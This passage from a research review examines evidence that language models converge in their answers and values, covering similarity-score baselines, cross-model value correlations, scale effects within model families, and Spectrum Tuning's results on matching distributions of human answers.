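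Two answers to the same prompt can get a high similarity score even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, scored pairs of same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this effect. The typical different-idea pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, which makes the 0.7 mark in Fortier and colleagues' results less striking but doesn't affect their finding that the later stages changed little.

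Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and many other images appeared less often. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, so the models can easily produce at least some of the alternatives.

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers and finds that, in 245 of 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers were. All eight exceptions involved Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, whose answers in languages other than English became incoherent. Very small models can therefore look diverse because they fail to answer coherently, and including them in a comparison would make models appear to become more alike as they get larger.

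### Do values converge as models grow?

Models that write alike may not have similar values, or the reverse. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested values more directly by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar valuations.

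Mazeika and colleagues describe this as convergence with scale, but they ordered the models by accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, not by number of parameters. Part of the trend may also come from noise. Weaker models chose less consistently, and inconsistent choices make any two sets of estimates look less alike. If two models had identical values and each estimate contained independent noise, their estimates would correlate at 0.5 when the noise had the same variance as the values, and at 0.9 when it had a ninth of that variance. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pre-training data causes the convergence, but they did not test this.

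Frontier models appear very similar on at least one measure. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten of them 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found that the weights they placed on ten basic values correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. People's weights varied widely. These overall weights can match even when models decide individual dilemmas differently. The result is consistent with Community Alignment, which found a narrow range of values in candidate answers from 21 models.

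Comparisons of different-sized models within a family do not show convergence. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relation between size and endorsement in Qwen 3 (8B to 235B), Gemma 3 (4B to 27B) or Mistral (12B to 123B). *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models generate distributions of preferences, for example for air travel in the US. The distributions from Llama 8B, 70B and 405B were very different, with Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.36 to 0.50, where 0 means identical. Changing the model size altered the most common outcomes far more than resampling from the same model did.

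These findings can all be true, because forcing a model to choose between outcomes is a different task from having it generate a population. Together, they are better evidence that today's strongest models share many values than that adding parameters causes them to.

### Training that keeps the spread

Post-training can directly teach a model to match a distribution of answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, assembled more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including individuals' survey responses, poems in a given form and random draws of numbers. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order, and the loss applies only to the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by matching the distribution of real answers. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, for instance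 to infer what a particular person tends to choose.

The table shows how well three models predicted individuals' answers to World Values Survey questions after seeing some of their other answers. Each cell gives the loss, where lower is better, and then the accuracy.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50; 42.1% | 4.10; 40.4% | 1.36; 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74; 41.1% | 4.35; 40.6% | 1.48; 44.3% |
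| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57; 41.6% | 1.76; 39.4% | 1.42; 41.7% |

Accuracy barely differs, but loss differs greatly. A loss of 4.10 means post-trained Gemma typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of under 2%, compared with 26% after Spectrum Tuning. Ordinary post-training left the model's best guess about as good as before but made the model far too confident, which is consistent with SimBench's finding that post-training hurts performance on questions where people's answers are divided. Spectrum Tuning achieved a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks the models had not trained on.

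The method didn't help on every task. When predicting individuals' choices between chatbot answers, post-trained Gemma was right 44.6% of the time and the Spectrum-tuned version 38.6%. The training contains no chat-style data, so a developer would have to combine it with whatever training makes a model a useful assistant. Sorensen and colleagues tested only one model size per family, so their results don't show whether larger models keep a distribution of answers more easily.

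The sets of reward functions that Halpern and colleagues proposed could also keep both answers in use. In the 60/40 case, a developer would train one policy to favour A and another to favour B. Even if a small β makes each policy narrow, choosing between them at random with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 still gives the two answers at about those rates. A developer could instead show users both policies' answers, merge those answers into one, or pick the policy that suits a particular user. Halpern and colleagues match the reward functions to annotators' votes, not the policies' answers, so the split remains only if each policy follows its own reward function.
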